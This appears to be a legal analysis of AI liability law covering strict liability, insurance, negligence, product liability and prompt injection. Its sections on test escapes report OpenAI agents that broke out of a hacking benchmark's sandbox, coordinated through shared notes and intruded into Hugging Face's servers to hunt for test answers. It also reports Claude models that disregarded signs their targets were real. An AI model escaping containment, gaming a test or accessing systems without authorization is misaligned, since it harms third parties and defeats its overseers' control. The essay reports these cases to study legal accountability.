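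The proposal depends on how often small accidents come before large ones. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, the damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. No one knows the ratio for AI, and a capable model that hides its aims could make the ratio very low.

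Existing law is also a serious obstacle to punitive damages. Strict liability is meant to spare plaintiffs from proving carelessness, but courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or reckless indifference, so plaintiffs would have to prove even more. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit.

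In a model that the economists Chen and Hua published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can benefit society by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy. But in the model, when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result, and regulation can do better.

### Reasons not to look

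Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would remove developers' legal incentive to avoid safety tests. Victims would no longer need internal documents to prove carelessness, but proof that a company ignored a known danger would still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

Under strict liability, test results that show what a model can do would be even more damaging to its developer, because a plaintiff would mainly have to prove causation. Negligence law partly offsets the incentive to avoid learning about a model's dangers, because skipping an obvious test is evidence of carelessness. Strict liability does not penalize skipped tests in this way, though a developer that can afford to pay for accidents would still want to know how to prevent them.

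Negligence suits also bring company documents into public view, because plaintiffs need them to prove their case. Ramakrishnan does not think this advantage is decisive, since plaintiffs who want punitive damages would seek the documents anyway. Adam Raine's parents, for instance, allege that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. He concludes that neither negligence nor strict liability gives developers enough reason to investigate and disclose risks, and that government bodies or independent experts should check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

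### Which failures each rule would cover

The hospital's chances under strict liability depend on what triggers the rule.

| Trigger | Theft | Jailbreak | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dangerous model | Liable, unless the crime is a defense | Liable, unless the crime is a defense | Liable |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Not liable | Liable, if online access counts as release | Not liable |
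| Harmful conduct by the model that no user intended | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Publishing weights or failing to secure them | Liable | Not liable | Liable only if the weights got out |

If developers were strictly liable for keeping a dangerous model, the quality of their security would not affect whether they had to pay. The hospital would not need experts on passwords or RAND's security levels, though it would still have to prove that the stolen model caused the damage. Safeguards against jailbreaks would not matter either, so the claim would no longer depend on whether the harm came from a security lapse or a harmful output.

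Strict liability would not necessarily change how much security a developer buys. In the earlier Hand test example, a developer that could pay for the harm would buy the first upgrade and skip the second under either negligence or strict liability. But strict liability would shift the remaining expected harm of $25 million a year from the victims to the developer, which would then count it when deciding whether to keep such a model at all.

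Rhode Island legislators have proposed a liability rule based on the model's conduct. The sponsors of an earlier version said in 2025 that it covered accidental harms that the user never intended. As Weil describes the principle behind the Rhode Island bills and a similar one in New York, the developer is liable, however careful it was, if a model does something that would be a tort for a person and neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or was negligent. Weil compares this with an employer's liability for its staff. A nightclub is liable when its bouncer breaks a patron's arm at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

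Under such a rule, the hospital would have a good strict liability claim after an escape, since the developer's staff had not told the model to attack anyone. It would have no such claim against the developer after a jailbreak or a theft, because the criminal intended the attack. A developer could leave its weights on an unguarded server and not be strictly liable for an attack by someone who stole them. The hospital would then have to rely on negligence and the custody duty.

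Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) also gives developers an absolute defense if their model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The defense extends to claims under existing law, so a developer that skipped a cheap and obvious safety test could avoid even a negligence claim if its diagnostic model met the standard of care for doctors. The technology industry association TechNet still opposed the bill. Its representative, Gilrein (2026), preferred a negligence standard and warned that the bill could make people who publish models strictly liable for uses they cannot control.

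The Future of Life Institute's bill is harder to classify. It does not mention theft and names only development, training and release as activities, but another clause makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". If this clause covers stolen models, the developer's liability has no end date. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights is liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, so it could be better off than one that tried to keep its weights secret and failed. A court could avoid this by limiting the broad clause to the three named activities, but the bill would then not cover thefts.

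Policymakers in Washington are debating AI liability but have not settled on strict liability. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would still require fault. Developers would be liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

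### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability helps victims only if the developer can pay. The biosecurity researchers Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues proposed compulsory insurance in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), after an experiment with a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose safeguards had been removed for about $200. The altered model gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus.

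Under their proposal, lawmakers would set a threshold of deaths or economic damage. A developer would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes above that threshold, whoever caused them, if it had published the weights, released them by accident, or lost them to an insider or an outside attacker. It would have to carry insurance for this liability or face severe criminal penalties. Treating publication and theft alike is reasonable because both put the weights beyond the developer's control. The proposal does not cover a jailbreak of an online service, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

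Insurance would also restore developers' financial reason to improve security. An insurer could inspect the developer's servers and test its model before setting a premium. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure, while a dangerous one on a badly guarded server would cost a great deal. In the example of the three safety programs, the comprehensive program becomes the cheapest for a developer with $50 billion of cover, if the premium falls with the risk. If the insurer cannot tell a good program from a bad one, the developer has little reason to pay for the better one.

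Weil would require insurance as soon as a developer starts using a model internally, and perhaps earlier, because a model can escape before its release. Gopal and colleagues would not require insurance for that risk unless the weights also got out.

The existing model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States. Each nuclear operator buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all operators contribute to a second layer, up to a limit. After the most serious accidents, operators give up their usual defenses, so victims need to prove only causation and damage. Henson recommends the same two layers for AI and a cap on liability. Weil rejects the cap because it protects developers from the largest losses, which he most wants them to fear.

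*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer whose members would be the frontier developers. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research. Since members would pay for each other's accidents, they would have a strong reason to object when a competitor left its model weights unprotected. However, an insurer with a handful of members could not spread a $200 billion loss very far, and a flaw shared by several of their models could produce many claims at once.

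Commercial insurers are pulling back from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). If no company will sell the required policy, compulsory insurance becomes a ban on whatever it applies to. Some supporters of the requirement might accept that result for the most dangerous models. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that liability alone only weakly deters catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. It presents collective insurance on the nuclear model as a possible long-term answer, but notes that nobody yet has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk that insurers could use to set prices.

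## Models that break out of test environments

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach hurt nobody, but it closely resembles the escape in the hospital example because no thief had copied the models and no customer had asked for an attack. Two lawsuits, a request for an injunction and several government inquiries have followed, though Hugging Face has not sued.

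### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, most of the activity came from an experimental model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a more restricted form, also took part.

OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without several protections that its customers' models have. It left out its usual system prompts, the classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests), and auto-review, a tool that has a second model check risky actions. According to its first public statement, the models also refused hacking tasks less often than usual (OpenAI, 2026).

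A sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, was supposed to make up for the missing protections. It had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through a shared internal service that did. In May, agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) began leaving each other notes on this service, and they later used flaws in it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
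|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes and others reaching the internet without permission |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the software service |
| June 27 | An alert leads security staff to an ExploitGym test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff discover the takeover and shut the service down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
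| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the agents' notes. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. They got in using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and previously unknown flaws in the company's software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the correct answers by then but believed that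 the grading program would also check how they had found them. The program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The agents had also used a few accounts on other companies' services, one of them to store stolen material.

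California disputes part of this history, alleging that OpenAI did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 led it to contact Hugging Face the next day. On either account, the intrusion had ended six days before OpenAI noticed anything.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings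 were real, but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

Anthropic's models could leave the test environment because its network access was already open. Carelessness is therefore easier to prove against Anthropic than against OpenAI, since a plaintiff would only have to show that someone should have checked the network settings before running a hacking test. But Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's agents, had been told that every target was artificial. A person who attacked a real company believing it was artificial would be making a mistake about the facts, so the comparison between the models' behavior and a crime is weaker.

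### Who has taken action

| Action | Legal basis | Remedy sought or available | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI, September 29 | State unfair competition law, relying on a computer crime statute | Injunctions and legal fees | No reported ruling |
| Florida's request, September 28 | Part of its June lawsuit over ChatGPT | Temporary ban on developing models without independent oversight | No reported ruling |
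| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Consumer protection | Depends on its findings | Confirmed in September |
| California v. OpenAI, November 16 | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | Injunctions, restitution, surrender of profits, penalties | No reported ruling |
| European Commission investigations | AI Act | Fines | Planned |

Hugging Face would have been the natural plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not take legal action. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying on the day OpenAI came forward that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST),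 then decided that someone else should sue.

LASST had not been hacked, so it could not sue directly under California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which allows suits only by the owner or lessee of a computer or its data. It sued instead under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and so lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. A private plaintiff must still have lost money or property to sue under this law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident.

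California precedent gives this argument some support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' organization to sue because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The organization had to have a genuine existing mission that the policy threatened, and the work had to be separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST is a legal group, so OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about the hack was part of preparing to sue.

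LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It will collect no damages even if it wins. The statute already forbids this conduct, and an order that repeats it would do little to prevent accidental access. Its practical benefit would be to let a judge punish a later violation as contempt of court. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

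California does not need to show an injury of its own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 separate cyberattacks. The number means little without the total number of tests.

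The state wants each of the two named defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 would cost OpenAI $400,000. The claim that OpenAI deceived the public could cost far more, because courts can count each misleading communication separately. On that basis, a California appeals court in 2022 upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order controlling how it tests models may still matter more than any penalty.

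The public nuisance claim is less certain. California courts have applied this doctrine more broadly than most. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers responsible for lead paint inside homes because they had promoted it for that use while knowing the danger. OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered hacking would help the state prove that the company knew the danger. But a nuisance is usually a lasting condition that a court can order somebody to clean up, and OpenAI had shut down the model mainly responsible by the end of July. The state responds that the danger lies in how OpenAI continues to develop and test its models, but it will need good evidence from after July to support this.

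Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. But a company can be liable even when it matches the rest of its industry, as the tugboat owner was in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Florida's request for a temporary injunction has a procedural weakness. The state sued on June 1, more than a month before the breach, and courts generally grant such injunctions only to prevent the kind of harm that the underlying lawsuit is about. Florida would have to connect hacking by unreleased models to a complaint about ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into risks to consumers covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney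 General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement describes the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI used it only internally. Whether the model was released would matter in a product liability case.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that a model that escapes from a laboratory is not undergoing a real-world test. The Commission could most easily answer that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part in the attack. The exemption fits such a model much less well than an unreleased prototype, even if OpenAI was testing a version with fewer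 safeguards.

### Was the containment careless?

None of these actions is a negligence suit, but the published record would give a negligence plaintiff more evidence than most people harmed by AI could expect to have.

OpenAI's best argument is that the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which OpenAI could not have repaired in advance. When it found the takeover on July 5, it blocked the vulnerable features, removed the shared password and told the software's maker about the flaw, but the agents then found a different one.

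This argument is weak because ExploitGym measures how well models find flaws. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to defeat ordinary software, with their usual safeguards off, and relied on ordinary software to contain them. The plaintiff could also point to the dates. A jury might accept that the danger was theoretical before June 27, but by July 7 OpenAI's security staff knew that agents in this test had taken over the software service, and the company restarted the tests with a repaired version of the same service. OpenAI also cannot rely on the fact that one team didn't tell another what it had seen in late May, because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

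Cheaper precautions were probably available. OpenAI could have loaded the necessary software in advance and cut the sandbox off from the service. It removed the service from that environment after the breach. California's evidence rules let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes it, but not to prove carelessness. OpenAI could also have taken the 198 unsolved tasks out of the test. In experiments after the breach, its usual system prompt and software setup made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. OpenAI describes some of these results as preliminary, but a clear instruction to leave outside systems alone would have cost almost nothing and would not obviously spoil a measurement of hacking skill.

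Foreseeability is more contested than California's complaint suggests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Delangue told an interviewer the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". But a plaintiff only has to show that OpenAI could have predicted that a model being tested for hacking might hack somebody, not that hundreds of agents would organize themselves through notes on a software service. OpenAI also cannot raise the superseding cause defense that protected Avis, because it has no criminal to blame. It could argue that Hugging Face's software and its users' exposed passwords contributed, which in California would reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

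Hugging Face would have more trouble proving damage than carelessness. It spent money on investigators and repairs, but no one was injured and copying a file does not destroy the original. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule strictly, refusing to let local businesses recover lost profits in negligence after a months-long gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. Hugging Face was more directly affected than those businesses because the agents took over its own machines, and it might persuade a court that a compromised server counts as damaged property. The hospital would not face this problem, because a patient died and its pumps were ruined.

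### The intent requirement

Hacking statutes let victims recover the losses that negligence law tends to exclude. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. The victim's losses must normally reach $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating an attack counts toward that figure. Hugging Face would easily meet that threshold, but it would have to prove that OpenAI intended the access.

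*United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned a graduate student who released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He wanted to expose security weaknesses but misjudged how fast the program would copy itself. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, not the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, but OpenAI's staff pointed their models at targets inside a sandbox and did not intend the unauthorized access.

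A plaintiff could try to prove intent from repetition. In tort law, a person intends a result if he knows that his conduct is substantially certain to cause it. A company that has lost control of its agents more than 80 times and keeps running the same tests knows that another escape is likely. But the official comments to the third *Restatement* limit this rule to harm that the defendant knows will reach a particular victim or a small group, because otherwise every large manufacturer would intend the injuries it can predict from its statistics. OpenAI did not know on July 7 that Hugging Face would be the next victim.

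The federal act also rules out private suits over the negligent design of software. A court would probably see a complaint about badly designed sandboxes and badly trained models as an attempt to get around that rule.

California's statute, on which LASST relies, requires that the defendant "knowingly" access a computer or cause someone else to access one. LASST could try to show knowledge through OpenAI's staff, who knew by late May that some agents had reached the internet, but not that they were attacking Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning is more damaging to OpenAI, because one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. If an engineer had written that, the law would probably treat the engineer's knowledge as the company's. To treat the agent's words the same way, a court would have to accept that software can act for a company as an employee does.

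### Why an employer's liability does not carry over to software

LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Employment law has a similar principle called vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully.

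If human employees had done what the agents did, OpenAI would probably have been liable. The agents were still trying to pass the test they had been given, and courts have held employers responsible for conduct much less connected to the job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some valves on the dry dock holding it, and the dock partly sank. The government had to pay, because a ship's crew creates a predictable risk of that sort of accident.

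The doctrine fails for software at an earlier step, because an employer's liability derives from the employee's own and so requires a person who committed a wrong. The official comments to the third *Restatement* of agency law state that a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot be a legal agent. Liability depends on whether that person used the program carelessly, as it would with a crane.

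A court could reasonably change this rule. Employers pay for their employees' wrongs partly because they profit from the work and can control how people do it. OpenAI benefits at least as much from its models, and it controls them more closely than employers control their staff. Legislators could also make this change by statute, as Rhode Island's proposed strict liability bill would for some conduct.

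Even then, two problems would remain. The first is how to choose a standard for judging the software. An employee is negligent if he takes less care than a reasonable person would, but a model may outperform every human programmer and then make an error that no child would make. If courts compared the model with a person, they would excuse a developer whose model was better than people on average but dangerously worse in some situations. If they compared it with a reasonable model, they would have to decide which of several very different systems was the reasonable one. Most of this difficulty disappears in hacking cases, because breaking into a stranger's servers is wrong for a person by any standard.

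The other problem is deciding who counts as the employer. When a small accounting firm uses a model to file its clients' taxes, the firm gives the instructions, but the developer shaped the model's behavior. When one company lends a worker to another, employment law can divide responsibility by examining who controlled the work, but neither the firm nor the developer can fully control what the model does. The escape during OpenAI's internal testing is a simpler case because OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

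### What AB 316 changes

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, which set this rule, has been in force since January 1, 2026.

A Canadian case shows the sort of argument the legislature had in mind. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. OpenAI has described the breach as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". AB 316 prevents OpenAI from using that claim as a defense in a California court.

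AB 316 removes a defense but does not prove any part of the plaintiff's case. A negligence plaintiff must still show carelessness, and LASST must still show knowledge. If OpenAI replies that none of its staff knew about the attack, it is denying an element of the claim, not blaming the software. LASST's use of the law has another weakness, because AB 316 refers to harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", and the agents' only effect on LASST was that its staff had to explain the attack.

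The strongest objection to AB 316 is that it bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which was already a losing argument, but allows a very similar one. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can tell the jury that its model invented a method of escape that no expert had predicted. That covers most of what the developer would have wanted to say about autonomy. The law may still help slightly, because a judge can stop a lawyer from moving from "we could not have foreseen this" to "the model did it, not us".

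### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that address the gaps the breach exposed. One is his malfunction doctrine, under which sufficiently serious misbehavior by a model would by itself get a negligence claim to a jury.

Negligence law already allows something similar for physical accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby, who could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody is careless, so the warehouse owner had to explain the accident. Product liability has a parallel rule for products that fail in ways that normally indicate a defect, and Ramakrishnan would bring that rule into negligence.

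Hugging Face would hardly need the malfunction rule, since OpenAI has published a detailed report on its own failures. The rule would help a victim of a model whose developer published nothing. Suppose the hospital can prove that an escaped model ruined its pumps, but the developer says only that it followed industry practice. Under the present rules, the hospital might lose before it learned that the developer had ignored an alert. Under the malfunction rule, the hospital would have a case as soon as it proved what the model did, and the developer would need to produce its own records to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

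The most serious objection is that the inference from escape to carelessness may be false. Barrels stay in warehouses if people take ordinary care, but nobody knows whether ordinary care keeps models in test environments. If half of all developers were careless and their tests ended in an escape 10 times in 1,000, against once in 1,000 for careful developers, 91 percent of escapes would come from careless developers. If careful developers had 8 escapes in 1,000 tests, the figure would fall to 56 percent, only slightly better than even. With the original escape rates but only one developer in ten careless, it would be 53 percent.

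If the inference is that weak, the rule amounts to strict liability, because jurors who have just heard about a dead patient may give little weight to statistics. Pusateri's statement that every major lab has the same problem is an early version of this defense. It could mean that no amount of care prevents escapes, or that the whole industry has been careless, and only evidence about each company's precautions can show which is true.

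The rule has another justification that does not depend on the odds. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain the injury, because they knew what had happened and he had been unconscious. Similarly, a developer knows far more than the victim about what its model was doing. This is a stronger argument for making developers produce their logs than for letting a jury decide without them. A court could reasonably adopt the rule for escapes, where the developer controlled the whole environment, but be slower to adopt it for a single strange answer to one of a chatbot's millions of users.

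### A duty for crimes without a criminal

Ramakrishnan's other proposal concerns the kind of loss that courts will compensate. Developers would owe a duty of care to people who suffer financial or emotional harm when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. In effect, developers would have to take reasonable care not to deploy an agent that does what would be a tort or a crime if a person did it.

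The proposal fits Hugging Face's situation almost exactly. A human intruder who caused the same losses would owe compensation under the hacking statutes. When the intruder is software, nobody has the required intent, and the economic loss rule may block the remaining claim against the careless company. Under the new duty, Hugging Face could recover the cost of its investigation if it proved, with or without the malfunction rule, that OpenAI was careless.

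The duty might allow the unlimited claims that the economic loss rule exists to prevent. Hugging Face serves a very large number of developers, and if a model's attack shut it down for a week, every company that depended on it could sue for its financial losses. This risk can be managed by allowing only claims that the victim could have brought against a human wrongdoer. The owner of a hacked server could then sue, but companies that only lost access to the service generally could not.

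The harder objection is that many crimes and intentional torts require a particular state of mind. A false statement is fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. When a sales chatbot gives a customer a wrong figure, the words are the same whether the error resembles a lie or an honest mistake, and courts have no accepted way to tell which it was. Ramakrishnan's example of a rogue sales agent that defrauds a consumer is an easy case only because he assumes the fraud. A plaintiff could point to the model's written reasoning, as LASST does, but that reasoning does not always reliably explain why the model acted. Making it the main evidence would also give developers a reason to stop recording it.

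Computer intrusion is a much easier case than fraud. The agents used other people's passwords to enter servers that the owner had closed to them, and a court can recognize that as a break-in without deciding what, if anything, the software knew. A court that wanted to try the new duty could start with intrusion and leave deceptive chatbots for later.

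## Whether the two liabilities can be separated in law

OpenAI's July breach was a containment failure, but the damage came from what its models did after they escaped. If the law treats the two as separate wrongs, a victim's rights depend on which one the court chooses. The hospital's three cases raise the same problem, as do several kinds of attack in which the security lapse and the harmful output are parts of one event.

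### The case for two liabilities

Negligence covers storing model weights, transferring them, giving a private party access for testing, and using a model internally. Ramakrishnan finds that product liability covers none of these, even if AI models are products, because it applies only to harm from a product that someone has sold or distributed.

This limit separates models that a developer has distributed from models that it hasn't, which is not quite the same as separating harmful outputs from security lapses. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer never releases a model but uses it as a sales agent on message boards to promote the company's other chatbots. The agent agrees with a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Nobody stole the model, and it did not escape, yet the brother has no product liability claim because the developer never distributed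 it.

Courts could interpret distribution more broadly. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California's Supreme Court applied product liability to a company that had leased out a truck with a defective ladder. Ramakrishnan points out that the companies in such cases all supplied goods commercially. A developer that uses a model only internally supplies nothing, so extending product liability to internal use would be a much bigger step.

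The other argument for separation is that different people do the work. Security engineers decide who can open the files, while researchers train and test the model. Choi explains that reasonable care varies with the skills of the group being judged. A court might expect an AI modeler to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but expect a worker who cleans training data to know only as much as a high school or college graduate. By the same reasoning, a jury would compare security engineers with other security engineers.

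The division of work between departments helps to organize a trial but rarely affects who wins it, because the plaintiff sues the company, which is liable for careless employees in every department. The division matters more if the company outsources some of the work, because companies are usually not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. Choi warns that this gives AI companies a reason to hire contractors for jobs such as compiling data.

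### Three objections and the anthrax case

Careless storage can be a wrong in its own right, however the stolen thing eventually does its damage. Anthrax is harmless in a freezer, and Robert Stevens died because someone put spores in the mail, but Florida's Supreme Court still recognized a duty to store them securely. Similarly, stolen weights injure people only through outputs, as when the hospital's pumps failed because of code that a model wrote, but that does not make the two liabilities one.

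A laboratory does not decide what anthrax does to the lungs, but a developer has a great deal of influence over what its model can do. A hospital harmed with a stolen model could therefore complain about the model's training as well as the server's security.

The care a developer owes in guarding a model also depends on what the model can produce. The anthrax ruling supports this, because the majority made the duty grow with the danger. The hospital would need the same evidence about the model's hacking ability whether its claim concerned the server or the safeguards. However, the danger only determines how much care the developer must take. Under negligence law, a developer with excellent security is not negligent merely because its model is dangerous, just as a laboratory with excellent security is not negligent merely because its anthrax is lethal.

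The last objection is that one safeguard often prevents both kinds of failure. The anthrax case is less useful here, because a lock on a freezer does not make the spores less deadly. The nearest parallel is a laboratory that works with a weakened strain, such as the Sterne strain used in livestock vaccines, so that a theft would do little harm. Similarly, a developer that leaves hacking ability out of a model reduces the harm from a theft, a jailbreak or an escape.

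Monitoring can also guard against several failures at once. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses one internal model to monitor the outputs of all its other models, including those it sells. The monitor misses a customer's attack on critical infrastructure. If the monitor is a component of the product on sale, the developer faces product liability. If it runs on separate machines and never communicates with the other models, it probably isn't a component, and only negligence applies. Ramakrishnan considers this distinction a bad reason for the developer's liability to change, because its mistake is the same in both cases.

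This is the strongest of the three objections to separating the two liabilities. Courts can treat insecure storage and harmful outputs as different wrongs, but they cannot assign every precaution to just one of them.

### Three tests for the dividing line

A court that wanted to separate the two liabilities could use any of three tests:

- **Careless act:** Did the developer fail in storing, transferring, granting access to or containing the model, or in training, testing and safeguarding it?
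- **Distribution:** Had the developer sold or distributed the copy that did the damage?
- **Precaution:** Would controlling who had the model have prevented the harm, or would changing what it produced?

The theft in the hospital example is the easiest case. The developer's carelessness was in how it stored the model, and it never distributed the thief's copy, even if it was selling access to the same model online. Better server security would have prevented the attack. Removing the model's ability to hack would also have prevented it, but the developer may have been right to keep that ability if it had legitimate uses.

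After the escape, the careless-act and distribution tests again point to a security lapse, because the developer failed to contain a model it was using internally. The precaution test is less clear. Cutting the test environment off from the internet would have prevented the attack, but plainly instructing the model to leave outside systems alone might have too.

The tests disagree even more about the jailbreak. The attacker got past the safeguards by claiming to be running an authorized security test. If the developer has a program that gives verified security testers extra access, and an employee let him join without checking his identity, the careless act was granting access. If his typed claim was enough to get the model to comply, the careless act was training a model that is too easy to manipulate. The attacker made the same claim in both cases. Under the distribution test, the jailbreak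 is a product case if online access counts as distribution. Either an identity check or a model trained to resist such claims would have prevented the attack.

The developer might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the attacker's prompts. Choi thinks this defense is uncertain, since courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes a criminal offense of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. That would make it easier to prosecute the attacker, but the hospital would still need a defendant who could pay damages.

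### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Suppose a pharmacy uses the developer's agent to process orders. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions to multiply one patient's dose by ten. The agent does so, nobody checks, and the patient dies.

The attacker never had the weights or an account, but briefly controlled someone else's copy of the model. This is an output case under the careless-act test, although engineers treat it as a security lapse. The developer guarded its servers properly and gave access only to an honest customer. Its likely mistake was training an agent that cannot reliably tell a customer's instructions from text in a document. The distribution test gives the same answer, because the pharmacy was paying for the agent.

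The pharmacy may also have been careless, since it could have required a pharmacist to approve dose changes. The developer could have built that approval step into the agent. Limiting what an agent may do without permission is much like access control, except that it restricts the model's own access rather than people's access to the model.

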